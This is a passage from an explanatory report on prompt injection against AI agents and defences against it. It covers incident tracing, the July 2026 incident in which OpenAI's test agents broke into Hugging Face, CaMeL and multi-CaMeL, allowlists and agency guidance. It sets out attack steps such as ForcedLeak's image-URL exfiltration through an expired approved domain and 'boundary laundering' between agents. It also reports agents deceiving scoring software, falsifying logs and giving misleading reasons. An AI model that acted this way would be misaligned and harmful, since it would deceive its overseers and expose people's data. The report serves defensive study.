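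Two runs are too few to detect an attack that works only some of the time. If a harmful call occurs in 30 percent of unchanged runs, the chance of missing it twice is $0.7^2$, or 49 percent. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes nine runs, since $0.7^9 \approx 0.04$. Testing 12 passages with nine runs each, plus nine unchanged runs, takes 117 runs. The investigator must also simulate the tools, or the assistant could email the prices to the customer again.

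### Whether recorded reasoning can be trusted

Recorded reasoning helps with tracing. When Yao and colleagues replaced the graph of decisions with one that linked calls only by time order, entry-point accuracy fell from 91 to 74 percent and the share of malicious calls recovered fell from 90 to 59 percent. But a model can give a plausible reason that was not the real cause of its action. AgentTracer matches each decision to a call that took place, which guards against invented actions but does not confirm the reason.

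Yun and colleagues found cases where an agent's stated reasons would have misled an investigator. They had agents list the inputs they were relying on before each tool call. In one set of 54 attacked runs, four led to a harmful action that qualified for tracing. In all four, the agent's list for the first harmful call left out the hostile input, although in two the agent had cited it earlier. The four cases involved one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and one bill-paying task. The lists were explanations written on request, which may be less revealing than a model's working notes.

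Evidence about agents' working notes comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning. METR found agents openly discussing how to deceive the software that scored their work, and OpenAI also found its models highly explicit about such attempts. METR suggests that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the content of their reasoning. If so, a model trained differently could write less candid notes.

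These transcripts show that recorded reasoning can reveal a motive that isn't clear from the actions alone. We can't use them to estimate how often the reasoning omits the real motive, because an agent that never wrote its motive down would not be among these cases. An investigator can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but still needs the original text and the resulting tool calls to support a finding.

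The investigator also has to know which document the agent meant. Yun and colleagues tested this on 64 saved actions from AgentDojo's banking tasks, with two language models as investigators. The agents had cited their inputs by labels such as "in-3". Only some versions of the evidence included a table linking each label to a stored record.

Without the table, one of the models, Sonnet, made unsupported claims about the cited source in 26 of the 28 cases that required it, though its guess was correct in 22 of them. A test that scored only the answers would have counted those 22 guesses as successes, but in a real investigation nobody could have checked them. Adding the table improved the supported findings of both models.

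### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it during an internal test of their hacking skills. This was not a prompt injection, since no outside attacker had planted instructions, but investigators faced the same task of connecting harmful actions to their source. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
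|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected agent activity on its research network. They link it to the hacking test but let the test continue. |
| 5 July | Another alert leads them to a compromised internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, and hacking tests resume on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
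| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual account activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted anomaly detection found it. OpenAI identified its own agents four days after that disclosure and nine days after the compromise began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

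The alert on 19 July concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials, an account and a server name, without needing the agents' reasoning.

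Reconstructing the whole attack took far more data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that doing this by hand was impractical. Hugging Face used its own AI analysts because, according to the security vendor Elastic, hosted models' safety filters had blocked the attack material.

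Hugging Face had only the agents' actions to go on, and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR had the agents' reasoning and over 70,000 of their messages and files, and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so searching for solutions would have made little sense to them.

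METR's records had gaps too. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made the log show one command while a different one ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That conflicts with METR's finding unless the monitors read a different record or OpenAI was describing other attempts.

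AgentTracer would have been a poor fit for this incident because it assumes an unaltered log, and cutting the log at the nearest request would not have helped much with runs that were often millions of tokens long. METR also could not rerun the tasks, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model.

The investigators relied on AI analysts that they often found unreliable. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript.

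### The minimum useful record

These methods and cases suggest what a company would need to keep:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The user's request, word for word | Which calls the task needed |
| Each call's arguments, result, account, destination and time | What the agent read, changed or sent |
| Each text in the context, with its source and a label tied to the stored copy | Where hostile text entered and which document the agent cited |
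| The agent's reasoning, if the model's provider supplies it | Why one call may have led to the next |
| The origin of each saved memory | Whether the attack began in an earlier session |

The agent's software should send these records to a store that the agent's account cannot edit. A company can record a credential's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the credential, instead of the credential itself. Two companies could then compare fingerprints to see whether they had found the same stolen credential.

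Most of this material is text that default logging leaves out, and storing it carelessly takes far more space than necessary. Suppose a run queries the model 100 times and each query adds 1,000 tokens to the context. Saving the full context every time stores 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens, while saving each new piece once stores 100,000. At four bytes per token and 10,000 runs a day, the first method stores 202 gigabytes a day and the second stores 4. The second method works only if the log also records which pieces were in the context at each query.

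Saving each piece of text only once doesn't make it less sensitive. A company could delete the text after a short period and keep the table of labels and sources longer. Yun and colleagues' table contained no text from the documents, but an investigator could still use it to check which record an agent had cited. Such a table would not show what a deleted ticket had said, so the company might know that the ticket led to the leak but be unable to prove that it contained an instruction.

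A short retention period can also erase the beginning of an incident. OpenAI's timeline starts 90 days before the alert of 19 July, on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to an internal service. With a 30-day limit, the records would have gone back only to 19 June, after the agents had begun leaving each other messages.

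## Limiting the damage when detection fails

Suppose nothing flags the planted paragraph in ticket 4182. The customer still gets the contract prices only if the assistant reads the paragraph, can open the contract and can send out what it finds. A company can break that path without recognising the attack, by removing one of the things the path needs:

| Control | What it removes | What it costs | How it fails |
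|---|---|---|---|
| Access for one task only | Most sensitive reads | Someone has to define what each task needs | The task itself needs sensitive data |
| Short-lived credentials | Later use of a stolen credential | A service that issues credentials on demand | The harm happens before the credential expires |
| Separate agents for reading and acting | Hostile text in the context of the agent that holds the tools | Detail lost when one agent hands over to another | The hostile text travels in the handover |
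| Approved destinations | Most ways out | Upkeep, and blocked mail to new recipients | The attacker controls an approved destination |
| Human approval | Outward actions that nobody has checked | Staff time | The approver misses the problem, or the software never asks |

The effects multiply, so removing two of the assistant's three sensitive reads would cut its 27 theft paths to nine.

### Access for one task

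The shared account is the easiest thing to change. When an employee opens ticket 4182, ordinary software can look up who filed it and issue a credential that covers only that ticket, that customer's mail and files, and the published policies. If each customer has about 20 linked items, the assistant can reach those 20 and a few policy documents instead of 500,000 files and emails. The software has to take the customer's identity from the ticket system's record. If the model set the limits after reading the ticket, the customer could write text in the ticket that caused it to grant wider access.

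The main effort in restricting file access by customer is linking every file to the right customer, and the model could still read a misfiled contract. Limiting only the tools is easier and stopped most attacks in Shavit's replayed logs, but it would not have stopped the hijacked run on ticket 4182, which used only tools that the task needed.

David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. The customer can't search the finance department's mail, so under this rule the assistant couldn't either, and it wouldn't find the refund date. The company could replace the mail search with a narrow tool that returns the refund status of the customer on the ticket. But companies would have to program a tool for each kind of question, which is part of the work they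 hoped to avoid by using an agent.

Permissions can also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical case similar to the support assistant. A company's ticket agent gets broad access at start-up, and nobody checks its permissions again. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent's cached permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request and replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done.

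Expiry would have helped against the Salesloft Drift thieves, who used stolen tokens for ten days. One-hour tokens would have cut that to an hour at most, unless the thieves could obtain new ones. Expiry does little against a hijacked agent, which acts while its credential is valid, as the support assistant did in 62 seconds.

### CaMeL: a plan the ticket cannot change

Splitting the work between two models gives more protection, because it keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses the tools. Willison proposed this design in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

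CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this design and adds checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. On ticket 4182 they would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a plan as a program in restricted Python: read the ticket, find out what the customer wants, search the mail and files for it, write an answer and send it to the customer.
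2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the ticket's text in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. When the plan needs something from that text, the interpreter gives it to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set form, such as a search phrase or a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
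5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The planted paragraph can't add a step, because the privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened the ticket, but it can still change a value. The quarantined model might return the other client's name as the search phrase, and the program would then follow the plan, fetch the contract and mail the prices to the customer.

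Only the policy can stop that. Suppose the company allows an email only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. If $T$ is the set of recipients, $V$ the values used in the email and $R(v)$ the people who may read value $v$, the interpreter sends it when:

$$T \subseteq \bigcap_{v \in V} R(v)$$

The interpreter blocks the email because the customer is not among the contract's permitted readers. The same policy also blocks the legitimate answer about the refund, since the customer isn't a permitted reader of the finance department's note either. To send that answer, the company would have to label refund dates as readable by the customer concerned or have an employee release the email.

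### How well CaMeL holds

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that running CaMeL on each agent doesn't make a system of several agents safe. In one demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator copied the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request, so it added the email to its plan and sent it.

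Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives messages between agents two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator, with 949 attacks per model in each configuration:

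| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, and nobody designed these attacks to defeat CaMeL. The GPT-5.5 row provides little evidence about CaMeL, because the model resisted every attack without it.

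Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL with no policies, so they measured only whether hostile text could change the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5 with CaMeL's policies off. None succeeded with the policies on, but the agents became far less useful. The category probably consists of attacks that change a value, such as the search phrase for ticket 4182, without changing the plan, which would explain why the success rate without policies is so much higher than 0.2 percent.

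Some requests defeat the separation by themselves. In two of the reruns without policies, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the attacker's text determined which branches ran. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation also involved a document directing a payment, which CaMeL's designers exclude from the attacks they try to stop. The other was arguably not an attack, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word and the quotation matched the text that AgentDojo's scoring code checks for.

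CaMeLoT deals with a different limitation. CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so an agent may work for a long time before it reaches a step that the policy forbids. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a diagram of every route the program could take and check all the routes before any tool runs. One of their rules covers payments:

$$AG(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted}))$$

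$AG$ means "at every step of every route," and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment with a tainted recipient or amount. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the route that breaks it and the model tries to repair the plan. The method can also enforce requirements on a whole run, such as that an agent must close or escalate every incident it opens. It treats loops cautiously and may reject safe plans. The payment rule would also stop the agent from paying a bill in a file when the user wants it paid.

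These tests used research software on benchmarks and sample workflows. They are good evidence that a fixed plan blocks most attacks that try to change which tools an agent uses, but a company would still have to write the policies that determine how safe and how useful its agent is.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Approved-destination lists are simpler, and they don't depend on how the agent plans. Willison considers the ways out generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. Salesforce had such a list for Agentforce, its platform for building agents that work with customer records. In July 2025 Noma Security found a way past it, an attack now known as ForcedLeak. The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the steps:

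1. The attacker fills in a company's public form for prospective customers and puts instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks the agent a routine question about the new entry.
3. The agent answers, but it also follows the planted instructions and looks up information about other prospective customers.
4. It adds an image to its answer, with the stolen information in the image's web address.
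5. The employee's browser requests the image, and the information arrives at the attacker's server.

The planted text was short and not especially clever. It contained questions about how many prospective customers there were, what colour red and yellow make, and which email addresses were on file, followed by a request for the image.

Step 5 should have failed, because Salesforce allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that one approved domain had expired but was still on the list. Noma's researchers registered it for about five dollars, and the data appeared in their server's logs. The list worked as designed, but it identified sites by domain name, and nobody had noticed that this domain was available to register.

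Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the list. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced a second list, Trusted URLs, which limits the addresses the agent can call or put in an answer. Noma published the flaw on 25 September, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

The second list is an improvement because it stops a bad address before it reaches the browser. But TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Many companies therefore maintain their own lists, and any domain on them can expire. A company should regularly confirm who controls each domain on its list and remove those it no longer uses.

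Even an up-to-date list of allowed destinations can let data through, as happened with EchoLeak. It also could not block mail to the customer who opened ticket 4182, because the support assistant has to answer that customer.

### Human approval

An employee who read the email about ticket 4182 before it went out would probably have wondered why an answer about a refund contained contract prices. But the employee would have needed to see the whole draft, because a confirmation box showing only the question "Send an email to the customer?" would have looked normal.

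In August 2025 Salesforce turned on confirmation for many of Agentforce's standard actions. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, this first covered changes to a customer's contact details and, eleven days later, cancelling orders, adding comments to cases and resetting passwords, among other actions. Salesforce also recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves. None of this would have stopped ForcedLeak, because the data left when a browser loaded an image, which required no confirmation.

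Salesforce told customers that its agents would ask for confirmation more often, but people who answer many such requests may stop reading them. The evidence for this approval fatigue is indirect, because the notice gives no figures on how often people refuse. Suppose an employee approves the support assistant's 40 emails a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. The employee would read 10,000 emails in a year of 250 working days and meet one attack. Axelsson's doubts about people's trust in unreliable alarms suggest that few would stay alert for that long, though approving emails is a different task.

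At 30 seconds per email, reading the emails takes 20 minutes a day. At the same rate, a company whose agents perform 10,000 outward actions a day would need 83 hours of reading a day, or about ten full-time employees. Approval therefore suits rare actions with serious consequences. The agencies recommend it where errors are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need it. If the agent made that decision, it could be manipulated into not asking for approval.

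### Do the limits remove what makes agents useful?

The most careful measurements of the cost come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test set for teams of agents. The losses are in percentage points of tasks completed:

| Models | Loss from CaMeL in each agent | Further loss from multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 21.6 | 3.2 |
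| Average of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | 13.4 | 0.85 |

The two strongest models lost much less than the average, and Peters-Gill and colleagues expect more capable models to work better under the restrictions. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so CaMeL worked reasonably well only after developers had described the format of every tool's output. The tests also ran without policies, and adding them would increase the losses. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and other lightweight defences, because CaMeL writes whole programs where an ordinary agent writes one call.

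The objection holds for open-ended work. If an employee asks an agent to go through the inbox and deal with anything urgent, the messages determine the next step, and a plan made before reading them can't cover much. Heavy isolation can have serious drawbacks even on ordinary tasks, as Maloyan and Namiot found when they blocked all data flow between servers.

Other limits barely reduce usefulness. The support assistant still has everything it needs for ticket 4182 without access to other clients' contracts. Sharma and colleagues also compared two defences with nearly equal leakage, and their results suggest that some of the lost usefulness comes from poor design.

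*The LLMbda Calculus* claims that another defence, RANDORI, does better, with near-perfect security and no loss of usefulness. If other researchers can reproduce that result, the objection becomes much weaker.

How much usefulness to give up for security depends on how much damage a failure would do. An employee can finish a task that the agent could not, but nobody can take back a leaked contract. Willison regards a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks as a failure, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1 percent. That standard makes sense for an assistant that handles contract prices or payments, but it seems too strict for one that can read only public help pages.

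### Official advice and vendors' advice

In joint guidance announced on 1 May, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems (CISA, 2026). They also suggest asking whether simpler automation would do, or whether the company could drop the process. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs, and deleting logs should require a person's approval.

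The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice later in 2026. In July it recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, which is less restrictive than allowing only low-risk tasks. In August it advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions.

David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model. Filters for known phrases don't work well, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection. He thinks a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The joint guidance, which his organisation co-wrote, does recommend injection filters. It also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, though that agent would add little if it read the same hostile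 text as the first.

The agencies and vendors differ most on which tasks an agent should have at all. Salesforce responded to prompt injection by requiring confirmation before its agents reset passwords or cancel orders, so the agents could keep doing both. Under the agencies' rule, an agent probably should not reset passwords. Salesforce earns money when customers use its agents, while the agencies lose nothing when a company decides not to use agents, so neither is neutral in weighing usefulness against risk.

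The support assistant, as the company first built it, would fail the agencies' test because its account could read every employee's mail, even though answering refund questions sounds low-risk. It could arguably pass if it had access only to one customer's records and a narrow tool for refund dates.
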